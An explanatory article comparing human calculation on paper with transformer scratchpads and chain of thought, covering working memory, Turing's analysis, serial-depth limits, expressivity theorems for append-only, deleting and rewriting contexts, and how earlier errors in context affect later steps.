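# How human pencil-and-paper work differs from transformer token scratchpads

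## How people calculate on paper and how transformers use a scratchpad

People who calculate with pencil and paper write down intermediate results so that they don't have to hold them in their heads. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often do something that looks similar when they generate intermediate text, called a scratchpad or chain of thought, before they answer. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. A small multiplication problem shows how the two methods are alike and where they begin to differ.

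Suppose a person is multiplying 47 × 86 on paper. She starts with 47 × 6, gets the carry wrong and writes 272. That looks too small, so she checks it by subtracting 3 × 6 from 50 × 6, which gives 282. She crosses out 272 and writes 282 next to it. She then writes 3760 (47 × 80) underneath and adds the two numbers to get 4042.

A language model can generate the same steps, slip and correction included, as one growing line:

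> 47 × 6 = 272. No, 7 × 6 is 42, so carry 4: 47 × 6 = 282. 47 × 80 = 3760. 282 + 3760 = 4042.

The line consists of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word or, as in this line, a number or a sign. The model cannot cross anything out, so the wrong 272 stays where it is and the model writes the correction further along.

Psychologists explain the need for paper by the limits of working memory, the small, short-lived store in which people hold whatever they are thinking about. The review *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* describes multidigit mental arithmetic as a series of simpler stages whose partial results a person must briefly store, and notes that carrying and borrowing add to the memory load. In 47 × 86, a person must remember 282 (47 × 6) while working out 3760 (47 × 80), which involves another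 carry. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, unrehearsed material lasts about 15 to 20 seconds. The same survey gives George Miller's old estimate of capacity, seven chunks plus or minus two, and Nelson Cowan's later revision to four plus or minus one, where a chunk is a group of items remembered as a unit. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes work in which capacity is lower still, about three chunks, when experimenters stop people from silently repeating the items.

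Researchers still disagree about what kind of limit this is. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two views, one that memory has a fixed number of slots and the other that items share a limited resource, so each gets less as more are added. The difference hardly matters for a half-finished multiplication, since forgetting a digit and remembering it imprecisely both spoil the answer. Writing 282 down removes the problem. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce what a person must remember or work out mentally.

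### Turing's human computer

The classic analysis of calculation on paper is *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), by the British mathematician Alan Turing. He wanted to define exactly what a fixed procedure can calculate. The "computer" he describes is a person, and according to the entry *Alan Turing* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he started from a child's exercise book marked off in squares rather than from any existing machine.

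Turing then simplifies the scene. Calculation doesn't require a two-dimensional page, so he replaces it with a tape, a long strip of squares. The person uses a finite set of symbols, because with infinitely many, some would differ too little to tell apart. She can take in only a limited number of squares at once, and has to look elsewhere on the tape to see more. As evidence of this limit, Turing notes that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Her states of mind are also finite in number, because with infinitely many, some would be so similar that she would confuse them.

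When a person calculates on paper, her next step depends only on the symbols in front of her and her state of mind. Each elementary step changes at most one symbol or moves her gaze a limited distance, and it may also change her state of mind. A device with one internal setting for each state of mind can do the same work. With minor differences, this device is what we now call a Turing machine.

Two details of Turing's account matter for the comparison with transformers. First, his machine can erase as well as write. He remarks that only the rough notes that assist the memory are liable to be erased, while the digits of the result stay. The 272 was a rough note in this sense. Second, Turing observes that a person can avoid complicated states of mind by writing more symbols on the tape, which is a mathematical statement of cognitive offloading. He justified the whole construction by the fact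 that human memory is "necessarily limited", but his argument works for any finite limit, whether four chunks or four thousand.

The analysis covers someone following a rule, but not how she acquired the method or why 272 looked wrong to her.

"State of mind" is a vague term to use in a definition, and later in the same section of his paper Turing offers a way to do without it. The worker can always stop and forget all about the job, provided he leaves a note explaining how to continue. Turing then imagines a worker who never does more than one step at a sitting, so each note must enable him to "carry out one step and write the next note". The note replaces the state of mind, and together with the symbols on the tape it determines everything that happens afterwards.

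We can therefore call a note complete if it and the symbols on the page are enough to carry out the next step and write the next note. The ordinary page for 47 × 86 doesn't meet this standard. If the person leaves just after writing 282, the page holds the problem, a crossed-out 272 and a 282, but no instruction to multiply 47 by 80 next, write the product underneath, or add. She can resume only because she remembers how to do long multiplication. A complete note would have to spell out the method and, since Turing's steps change one symbol at a time, do so digit by digit, including the current carry.

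Even a complete note depends on the worker knowing how to read it and act on it. Turing assumes a standard form for the notes and fixed rules for the worker's behaviour. So whether a note is complete always depends on the reader. A note that is complete for someone who knows the times tables can be useless to someone who doesn't.

### The generation loop

A transformer produces its line of text by repeating one cycle. Suppose the line so far ends with "47 × 6 =".

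1. The program turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (often thousands of them), which the network can process.
2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention works out, for every token, which earlier tokens are relevant to it, and mixes information from their vectors into its own. A second part of the layer, the feedforward network, then transforms each vector separately.
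3. From the final vector of the last token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In this example "282" might get most of the probability and "272" a little.
4. The program draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the line.
5. The longer line becomes the input, and the cycle starts again.

Steps 1 to 3 make up a forward pass, which is one run of the input through all the layers to produce the probabilities for the next token. The model's context is all the tokens it can use at that point, whether a user supplied them or the model generated them. If step 4 draws "272", then 272 becomes part of the context for every later pass.

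The software stores certain internal vectors for each token so that it doesn't have to recompute them on every cycle. The model uses these vectors through attention when it processes later tokens. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with every token and can be rebuilt from the tokens alone.

The transformer therefore resembles Turing's desultory worker in that it does one step per sitting. The tokens written so far determine the probabilities for the next token. In that formal sense, they are always a complete note for the model that wrote them, but nothing in the loop requires the model to write a note that a person or a different model could use.

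### Where scratchpads came from

The term "scratchpad" comes from *Show Your Work* (2021), by Nye, Andreassen and colleagues at MIT and Google. Language models at the time could write passable computer code but failed at long addition. Given only a few examples, GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, struggled with numbers of more than three digits. Nye and colleagues attributed the failures partly to asking for the whole answer in one forward pass, which gives a hard sum the same amount of computation as an easy one. They kept the network's architecture but wrote out the steps of school addition in the training text, so that models learned to generate those steps before the answer.

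For 29 + 57, the training text has one line per step. The line after the first step lists the digits still to add (2 and 5), the digit already found (6) and the carry (1). The next line has no digits left to add, a result of 86 and a carry of 0. Anyone who knows the rule can produce each line from the one before, so these are complete notes in Turing's sense. They include even the carry, which most people keep in their heads or jot in the margin.

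Nye and colleagues trained models of various sizes on sums of up to eight digits, then tested them on nine and ten digits. Models without the scratchpad failed completely on the longer numbers, while the accuracy of models with it rose steadily with size. To check whether the extra text had simply taught the models more about addition, they took models trained with the scratchpad and retrained them to answer directly. The earlier training brought no significant benefit, which suggests that a model needs the written steps while it does the sum. The scratchpad did worse than direct answers at predicting the output of short Python programs when the training set held only 374 problems, with 5% accuracy against 10%. With far more training traces, it reached about 27%.

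*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models needed no special training to write out intermediate steps. The researchers wrote eight worked examples in everyday English and placed them before the question. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still distinguishes a scratchpad, which it describes as a workspace whose stored results later steps reuse, from a chain of thought, which it describes as a looser sequence. The two differ in how people lay out the text, but in both cases the model adds tokens to its context and uses them to generate later ones.

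### Why the extra tokens help

Engineers fix the number of layers in a transformer before training, and each layer needs the output of the one below. This limits the transformer's serial depth in a single pass, which is the number of steps that each depend on the result of the last, although it can do a very large amount of work in parallel.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, worked out such ceilings for Gemma 3, a family of Google models. They broke the network down into simple operations on one or two numbers and counted the longest chain from input to output. For the smallest model the count is

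depth ≤ 4370 + 8 · log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the context. At the model's maximum length this comes to 4,490, and for the largest Gemma 3 model the figure is 11,662. These are upper bounds, and a cleverer arrangement of the same computation might be shallower. The formula also shows how little a longer text helps by itself, since doubling T adds eight steps.

Generating tokens lets a transformer get past the limit on sequential steps in a single pass. Each token comes out of the top layer and is fed back in at the bottom, so the next pass can start from a finished result with all its layers still available. Once 282 is written, for example, the model no longer has to use layers to derive it. By the same count, generating a hundred tokens allows the smallest Gemma model up to 449,000 sequential steps. A problem as small as 47 × 86 may fit into one pass anyway. The limit matters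 for longer chains of dependent steps, and complexity theorists have proved theorems about which problems exceed it.

In an experiment that fits this account, Wei and colleagues prompted models to write a row of dots instead of the worked steps, with as many dots as the needed equation had characters. The models did about as badly as with no steps, so they concluded that extra computation alone did not explain the gains from worked steps. The depth argument suggests that this is because a dot gives the model another pass but, unlike a written 282, doesn't carry a partial result back to the bottom layer.

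The same three digits serve different purposes in the two cases. The person could think for as long as she liked without writing, but she has trouble remembering the intermediate results. The transformer can access the entire line through attention, but it can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps per token, so writing the digits gives it more steps. Nye and colleagues also counted storage among the benefits, since a model that can refer back to its scratchpad need not carry every intermediate value in its internal vectors. But explaining the scratchpad only as a memory aid, like paper, leaves out the additional steps it provides.

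For the most part, the number of layers still seems to be a real limit in 2026. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, put leading models at around 100 layers, about the same as GPT-3 six years earlier. However, a design called recurrent depth runs the same layers several times before producing each token. IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces a public controversy over recurrent depth to an article in The Information that said OpenAI was testing it. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats its link to Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, as rumour. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the computation depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, a statement that Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) also quote in *An Operationalization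 of Opaque Serial Depth*. If he is right, the limit has changed, but not by much. Sheffield and colleagues point to a more radical design, the full-bandwidth transformer, which passes internal vectors from one token to the next and could build up long chains of steps with no readable text in between.

### Imitation, and two questions to keep apart

The loop explains what a scratchpad makes possible, but what a model writes there depends on its training. Most of that training is imitation learning, in which a system learns to reproduce a demonstrator's recorded behaviour. Here, the network learns to predict each token of human-written text from the tokens before it. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to bring each prediction closer to what the human wrote. Nye and colleagues already proposed rewarding models for correct answers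 instead of supplying the steps, and current models are commonly trained this way as well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that reward training has so far shaped the chain of thought less than imitation has, but warn that this could change if developers scale it up.

One question is whether a scratchpad can support the same computations as paper. This is a question about the architecture, so we can assume any parameter values when answering it. Another is whether training on human notes yields the reasoning behind them, which depends on what the training procedure finds and how much of the reasoning was written down. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* reports researchers' caution that a proof that transformers can in principle solve a problem does not imply that a model will learn the solution. Wei and colleagues observed such a failure in 2022,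 when their smaller models imitated the worked examples in fluent prose that made no logical sense.

Nye and colleagues generated their training notes from an algorithm, so the notes left nothing out. Human notes are rarely that complete. On the page for 47 × 86, 272 is crossed out and 282 is written beside it, but the person didn't write down the quick comparison with 300 that prompted her correction.

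## Erasable pages and append-only records

The wrong 272 stayed in the model's line because a scratchpad is append-only, meaning the model can add tokens at the end but can't change or remove earlier ones. Turing's machine can erase, so it isn't obvious that a transformer with a scratchpad can do every calculation the machine can.

When bookkeepers find a wrong figure in a ledger, they leave it in place and add a later entry that overrides it. A transformer can correct mistakes in its scratchpad the same way.

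### A log in place of a page

A page with only three squares, A, B and C, could hold a binary number. A holds the ones, B the twos and C the fours, and all three start at 0. To add one, the worker starts at A and changes each 1 to a 0 until she reaches a 0, which she changes to a 1. This is ordinary carrying in base two instead of base ten. Counting from 0 to 5 takes eight changes, and the page never holds more than three digits.

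Without an eraser, she can write down the changes instead. The middle column below is her log, and the right-hand column shows what an erasable page would hold at the same moment.

| Entry | Change | Erasable page (C B A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 2 | A = 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 3 | B = 1 | 0 1 0 |
| 4 | A = 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 5 | A = 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 6 | B = 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 7 | C = 1 | 1 0 0 |
| 8 | A = 1 | 1 0 1 |

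To find the value of B, she looks for the latest entry that mentions it. That is entry 6, so B is 0. Entry 3 also mentions B, but it is out of date and she ignores it. To go from 5 to 6, she looks up A (entry 8, a 1) and appends A = 0, then looks up B (entry 6, a 0) and appends B = 1. The latest entries now give 1 1 0, which is six in binary, the same digits an erasable page would hold, and she has erased nothing.

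Attention is well suited to this kind of lookup. It has to find the entries that mention a given square and give the most weight to the latest one.

### One token per step

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) turned this idea into a theorem about Turing machines. For every machine that finishes within a polynomial number of steps (at most some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³), there is a transformer that simulates it by generating one token per step, plus one token for each symbol of the final output.

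Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Unlike the entries in the table, a token doesn't include the square's number. But the machine moves at most one square at a time, so the current square's number is the sum of all the moves so far, with +1 for right and −1 for left.

1. One attention head averages the moves in the record. An average is a sum divided by a count, so the result is the square's number divided by a figure that grows with the record. The same square 2 might appear as 2/5 at one point and 2/8 at another.
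2. The network removes the divisor. From the position x/i it forms the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and applies layer normalisation, a standard component that here rescales the vector to length one. The i cancels, so square 2 gets the same vector whenever the machine visits it.
3. Another head compares this vector with those of earlier tokens. For squares numbered q and k the score is (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)), which equals 1 if q = k and is smaller otherwise. A tiny extra term favours later tokens, so the most recent write to the square wins.
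4. The feedforward network now has the machine's state and the symbol in the current square. It applies the machine's rule and outputs the next token.

The scores in step 3 can be extremely close. Squares 2 and 3 get 0.990, which is easy to tell from 1, but squares 100 and 101 get 0.999999995. The network therefore needs more precise numbers as the record gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer has a fixed number of layers, but they assume that the number of bits in each internal number grows with the logarithm of the total length.

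Merrill and Sabharwal make three further assumptions. First, attention is "saturated", so a head splits its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens and gives none to the rest, whereas a real head gives every token some weight. Second, each token can attend only to earlier tokens, not to itself. Third, a layer can normalise a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole, which they describe as a slight generalisation of the usual design.

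### What the intermediate steps add

The theorem matters because transformers that answer immediately are much weaker. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place the problems they can solve within a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve if their gates can count, for example by testing whether more than half of their inputs are on.

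Many ordinary-looking problems probably lie outside TC⁰, though this depends on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples include following a finite-state machine (a device with a fixed set of states and no tape) through a long input, deciding whether a path of one-way links leads from one point in a network to another, and solving systems of linear equations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trace the benefit of intermediate tokens to serial computation. The TC⁰ limit is the same limit on serial depth, stated for inputs of every length.

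How much a transformer gains from a scratchpad depends on how many tokens it may generate. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is small, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete problem where so few steps would help. A number proportional to the input length is enough to simulate any finite-state machine.

With polynomially many tokens, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The simulation shows that the transformer can solve every problem in P. It can't solve problems outside P because an ordinary computer can run the transformer in polynomial time, with work for t tokens that grows only a little faster than n² + t². Theorists often treat P as the class of tractable problems, but Merrill and Sabharwal caution that running a large transformer for a polynomial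 number of passes is likely to be intractable in practice.

So for calculations of polynomial length, a transformer can do without an eraser and still compute everything the machine computes.

### Time against space

The log has an entry for every step, while the page needs only as many squares as the calculation uses at once. A machine that runs for T steps in S squares therefore leaves a log of length about T, not S.

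The difference grows quickly. A binary counter with ten squares can count from 0 to 1,023. Its squares change 2,036 times during the count, so the log needs 2,036 entries to replace a page of ten digits. With twenty squares, the counter reaches just over a million, and the log needs more than two million entries.

A long record is also slow to use, because each attention head compares every new token with all the earlier ones. A single head makes about two million comparisons while the model writes the log of the ten-square counter.

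Ten binary squares can hold 1,024 different patterns, and each additional square doubles the number. A small erasable page can therefore support an exponentially long calculation. Someone solving a puzzle often tries a possibility, finds that it fails, erases it and tries another, so the page stays small however long the search takes. An append-only record keeps every failed attempt, so it grows as the search continues.

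### Deleting finished work

One remedy is to let the software around the model delete text. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, combined an ordinary transformer with a single deletion rule. The model learns to generate three marker tokens, CALL, SEP (for "separator") and RETURN. Whenever they form the pattern on the left, the program replaces the text with what is on the right:

> context, CALL, thoughts, SEP, answer, RETURN → context, answer

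Suppose a model trained in this way on multiplication generated the following:

> 47 × 6 = CALL 272. No, 7 × 6 is 42, so carry 4. SEP 282 RETURN

The program would shorten it to:

> 47 × 6 = 282

The wrong 272 and its correction are gone. The software also has to recompute the stored vectors for 282, because the model produced the old ones while the deleted text was still in its context. Calls can contain other calls, so the software can delete a finished sub-calculation before the larger one ends.

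Yang and colleagues tested PENCIL on search problems. In SAT, the model must decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. QBF is harder because the formula must hold under both values for some of the variables. The obvious procedure for either problem is to try a variable as true, then as false, and do the same for the next variable within each attempt. PENCIL's markers enclose each attempt, so only its result remains.

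For formulas with ten variables, deletion cut the longest sequence from 151,661 tokens to 649 on QBF and from 13,804 to 2,507 on SAT. With deletion, a model with about 10 million parameters scored 100% on both sets of ten-variable test problems. The same model with ordinary chain of thought scored 50% on SAT, no better than guessing. Its QBF score is 73% in the paper's results table but 61% in the text. Both figures are close to the 66% scored by a model that answered immediately.

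All the models had a context window of 2,048 tokens, the most text they could use at once, and Yang and colleagues cut off anything longer. The ordinary QBF record was about 74 times that length, so the comparison shows what happens when a record outgrows the window. It doesn't show that a complete record would have been useless. In a separate test on smaller QBF problems, they removed the limit so that both methods could in principle reach perfect accuracy. PENCIL still learned faster for the same amount of computation, because each of its tokens had less text to attend to.

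They also tried Einstein's puzzle, which asks who lives where and who owns the fish, given a list of clues such as "the green house is immediately to the right of the one with the birds". On the full version, with five houses and five kinds of attribute, a 25-million-parameter model answered 97% of the questions correctly with deletion and 25% with ordinary chain of thought. On the three-house version, where the records are short, both methods reached 99%.

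In all these tests, the researchers generated the training texts with solving algorithms they had written by hand, which put the markers in the right places. The model learned to imitate these deletions and didn't have to discover which thoughts were safe to delete. The tests don't show whether language models can learn that from less orderly material.

Yang and colleagues also proved that, for any Turing machine, some transformer of fixed size can simulate it under PENCIL. If the machine takes T steps and uses S squares, the total number of tokens the transformer generates is at most proportional to T, and the maximum length of its sequence is at most proportional to S.

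The proof depends on a summary, a short text that determines everything the machine will do next. A Turing machine's summary consists of its current state, the position of its head and the symbols on its tape, which together make a complete note in Turing's sense.

The transformer in the proof keeps logging steps until the record is more than twice as long as a summary would be. It then writes the summary, and the program deletes everything before it. Writing a summary after every step would also keep the context short, but the model would use most of its tokens for copying.

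For the ten-square counter, the model could start from a ten-digit summary, add ten log entries and then write a new summary. Counting to 1,023 this way takes about 4,000 tokens, twice as many as the plain log, but the context never holds more than about 30 tokens. Summarising after every entry would take more than 22,000 tokens.

With a context of polynomial length, PENCIL can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Ordinary chain of thought with the same context length can solve only problems in P. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is larger, though again nobody has proved it. The construction assumes the same all-or-nothing attention as Merrill and Sabharwal's, a particular kind of feedforward layer, and position numbers fed directly to the network.

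### Summaries with rounded numbers

Real transformers don't meet these assumptions. Their attention uses softmax, a function that spreads some weight over every token, and they round their internal numbers to 16 or even 8 bits. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) showed that the simulation can work under those conditions too.

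They studied what they call summarised chain of thought, in which the model works for a while, writes a summary between two marker tokens, and then continues with only the summary as its context. For a machine that takes t steps and uses s squares, each stretch of text has length O(s) and the total length is proportional to t plus the length of the input, which are essentially the same bounds as PENCIL's.

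The main change is how the network represents a position. Merrill and Sabharwal encode it in a few numbers with finely spaced values, while Brösamle and Eckstein write it in binary digits, so that the internal values are all −1, 0 or 1. Softmax and rounding introduce small errors, but a feedforward layer can correct them as long as they are no more than a quarter. To find the latest write to a square, the network does a binary search that takes one layer per digit of the position.

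This makes the network larger. Its depth and width have to grow with the logarithm of the largest amount of space it must handle, so a longer tape eventually needs a bigger model, though the growth is slow. The precision hardly has to increase. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit number format is enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. They also argue that the older constructions can fail on short contexts even with 32-bit numbers. For example, a 32-bit number would round the score of 0.999999995 for squares 100 and 101 to 1, so the two squares would look the same.

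To see whether the theory mattered for training, they taught small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure for Sudoku. With a summary after every 512 tokens of work, a six-layer model learned the procedure well. The same model without summaries, trained on searches of up to 16,384 tokens, began to fail well before that length. Adding two layers fixed the problem, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, as one would expect from their theorem.

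A larger model with summaries, trained only on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles. Each of these takes between one and nine million tokens of ordinary chain of thought. Sudoku is a favourable case, because a half-finished grid takes up the same space however long the search runs. As with PENCIL, a program generated the training texts, so each summary contained exactly what the solver needed. There is no such guarantee when software agents summarise their own work.

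### Forgetting the oldest tokens

A model can also reuse space without deletion markers or summaries. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, considered a sliding-window transformer, which generates each token from only the last s tokens. Older tokens leave the window one at a time.

Their transformer uses the window as a queue. It reads the oldest token just before it drops out, works out what should replace it, and appends the replacement at the end. Suppose the window holds A = 1, B = 0, C = 1, which is five in binary with the lowest bit first. To add one, the model reads A = 1 and writes A = 0, storing the carry as part of the token. It then reads B = 0 and writes B = 1, and copies C = 1 unchanged. The original three tokens have now dropped out, and the window holds A = 0, B = 1, C = 1, which is six. A person working this way would copy the whole page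 onto a fresh sheet for every change and throw the old sheet away.

With this construction, Li and Wang proved that such a transformer with a window proportional to s can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in space proportional to s, provided that s is at least the length of the input. The converse, that a Turing machine can simulate the transformer, is simple to show, since the machine can store the last s tokens on its tape and work out the next one.

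The transformer in the proof has one layer and one attention head, and neither its parameters nor its precision grow with the input. But it relies on all-or-nothing attention and a special position encoding, the signal that indicates how far back each token lies. This encoding has to pick out the oldest token, so it must be adjusted for every window length.

Because of all this copying, simulating a machine that runs for t steps on s squares takes on the order of t × s tokens. The ten-square counter would take about 10,000 tokens with a window of about ten, compared with 2,036 in the plain log. A follow-up paper, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025), reduces the tokens needed per machine step from about s to about sᶜ, where c can be as small as one likes if the network has enough heads and layers.

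Li and Wang also cite a recent theorem by Williams, which implies that a gap between time and space is very general. Any computation that takes t steps on a multitape Turing machine can be reorganised to use space of order √(t log t). For a long enough computation, a record of every step therefore always takes up much more space than the computation needs.

### Rewriting in place

The methods so far all add tokens at the end and save space by removing old ones. A masked diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order and often several at a time. This may look closer to working on paper, where a person can write anywhere on the page.

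But in the standard version, the model can't change a position once it has filled it in. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proved that this restriction matters more than the order of writing. With room for S tokens, such a model can't solve problems that need more than roughly S³ consecutive steps, and left-to-right models have the same limit. Writing in any order adds nothing by itself, because a left-to-right model with a few extra layers can write each token along with its position. *LED* (2026) also traces a limitation of masked diffusion to the model's inability to revise positions. It finds that a model that fills in small blocks of text can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with a logarithmic number of steps in any order.

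Yang and colleagues then let the diffusion model turn a token back into a blank, much like erasing it, and insert or delete blanks. The required context falls to O(S), as in PENCIL, and the number of rounds matches the best possible time on a parallel computer. Their theory assumes a fixed number of layers, internal vectors whose size grows with the logarithm of the input length, and attention in both directions across the text.

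The most striking example is parity, the question of whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A model that can delete looks at the first two digits. If either is a 0, it deletes the 0s, and if both are 1s, it deletes the pair. It repeats this until at most one digit is left. A network with about 200 parameters learned the rule from rows of two digits and then gave the right answer for rows of every tested length. Parity is also easy to compute with an append-only record, so the advantage of deletion here is that each step is simpler and was easier to learn.

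On Sudoku, the rewriting model solved 99.28% of the puzzles after training on 100, while a much larger left-to-right model trained on 1.8 million solved 87.18%. Yang and colleagues took the left-to-right figure from an earlier paper instead of training that model themselves. Brösamle and Eckstein's results show that a left-to-right model can become very good at hard Sudokus if it writes summaries, so the puzzle doesn't require rewriting in place.

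Yang and colleagues proved, under an unproved complexity assumption, that no left-to-right transformer with a fixed number of layers can in general follow a log that records each edit as an operation, a position and a token. Such a log would be a natural way for a left-to-right model to track edits to a page.

The log might be hard to read when it records insertions and deletions. In the three-square log, B always refers to the same square. But if the model inserts a token near the start of a text, everything after it moves along by one, and "position 5" now refers to a different token. Attention then can't find the latest entry just by matching addresses.

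The problem also appeared when the researchers trained a left-to-right model to reproduce the edits in a network-cutting task, where the goal is to separate two points by removing as few links as possible. The model's accuracy was 90% on networks with four points, 43% with five and 0.3% with six, while the editing model stayed above 99.9% up to ten. The theorem applies to logs with a fixed, small number of tokens per edit. Yang and colleagues note that the left-to-right model can succeed if it is allowed to write more, for instance by occasionally restating the current text in full.

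### What has to grow

Many papers summarise results of this kind by saying that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that they can compute anything a Turing machine can. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that this summary often conflates two claims. One is about a single fixed model that handles inputs of every length. The other is about a family of models, in which longer inputs get a model with a longer context or more precise numbers. Many of the proofs are about families. Cui and colleagues think these proofs give useful bounds on resources but don't establish Turing-completeness in the usual sense, which requires one fixed machine.

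The objection applies clearly to Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, where the precision grows, and to Brösamle and Eckstein's, where the network grows. Li and Wang come closer to using a single model, since they change only the context window and its position encoding.

Both transformers and people need storage that can grow if they are to compute indefinitely without repeating themselves. A fixed model with a fixed context length has only a finite number of possible contexts. If it always picks the most probable token, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier context, after which it repeats itself forever. The same is true of a person with a fixed supply of paper and, as Turing assumed, a finite number of states of mind. Turing's machine avoids this limit because its tape never runs out.

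The lack of an eraser therefore makes the record longer, but it doesn't limit what a transformer can compute as long as the context can grow. When the context can't grow, much depends on how the surrounding program manages it as it fills up. Cui and colleagues show that different ways of managing the context can give the same kind of model sharply different computational power. For example, with space for 100 tokens, a plain log of the ten-square counter runs out of room before the count reaches 60, while a model that deletes or recopies can continue to 1,023.

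All these theorems show that suitable weights (the network's parameter values) exist. Researchers chose the weights by hand or proved that someone could, without training the network. Brösamle and Eckstein give an example where training has trouble finding such weights. They prove that a transformer can follow any finite-state machine up to a given input length without writing intermediate steps, yet transformers are hard to train on such tasks.

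## Mistakes and discarded work that remain in the context

The person who wrote 272 could have corrected it in three ways. She could have erased it, leaving only 282 on the page. She could have crossed it out, as she did, which left the wrong number legible but marked it as void. Or she could have left it alone and written "47 × 6 is really 282" further down to override it. A plain token scratchpad allows only the third kind of correction.

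When a person crosses out a wrong result, such as 272, anyone who looks at the number also sees the line through it. A transformer corrects 272 in later tokens, such as "No". Each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the stored vectors for 272 are already final when the model generates the correction. If the model attends to 272 later, it gets the same vectors as if 272 had never been corrected. It has to find the correction separately and give that more weight.

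The theorems about logs assume that attention always picks the latest entry over outdated ones. Trained models are not guaranteed to do this, so researchers have measured how much old errors affect them.

### How old errors affect later steps

An uncorrected error can make later results wrong. If the 272 had been left uncorrected, the final sum would have been 272 + 3760 = 4032, which is also wrong. *FoE* (2026) describes such errors as trees, in which each wrong value leads to others that rely on it. Correcting the 272 largely stops these errors, but if only the 4032 is corrected, the 272 can still cause more. People working on paper face the same problem.

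It is less obvious that an error should affect steps that don't rely on it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary in which each five-letter word stands for a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, added its number to a running total and output the new total, with no intermediate text.

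A step counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. For example, if the total should be 40 but the model has written 30, and the next word stands for 12, then 42 counts as correct. An earlier mistake therefore doesn't automatically make later steps count as wrong.

All the models except the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the runs went on.

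This decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm. But accuracy at turn 100 fell further with every increase in the share of errors, and larger models were no less susceptible to this effect.

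The researchers suspect that the cause is imitation learning, because a text full of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another wrong sum. If so, the model's mistakes partly reflect good prediction. The researchers point out that people usually get better at a task as they repeat it.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect, and they could complete far more steps within one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without a chain of thought, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

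In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. Across eight tasks in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, accuracy was typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower than when the models solved the problem from scratch.

The drop varied a lot between models. On difficult questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one incorrect draft cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 got 141 of 160 attempts right with the draft and 142 without it, but on the 2025 questions its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 81.7%.

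To see what the models were taking from the drafts, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations, and two attempts are more similar when fewer changes are needed to turn one tree into the other. Models produced trees closer to an incorrect attempt after reading it than when they started from scratch. They kept some of the attempt's structure without copying it outright.

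The researchers then said in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warned the model not to copy it. This is about as close as an ordinary context gets to crossing something out. Accuracy still fell substantially on every benchmark except MMLU, which tests knowledge more than reasoning.

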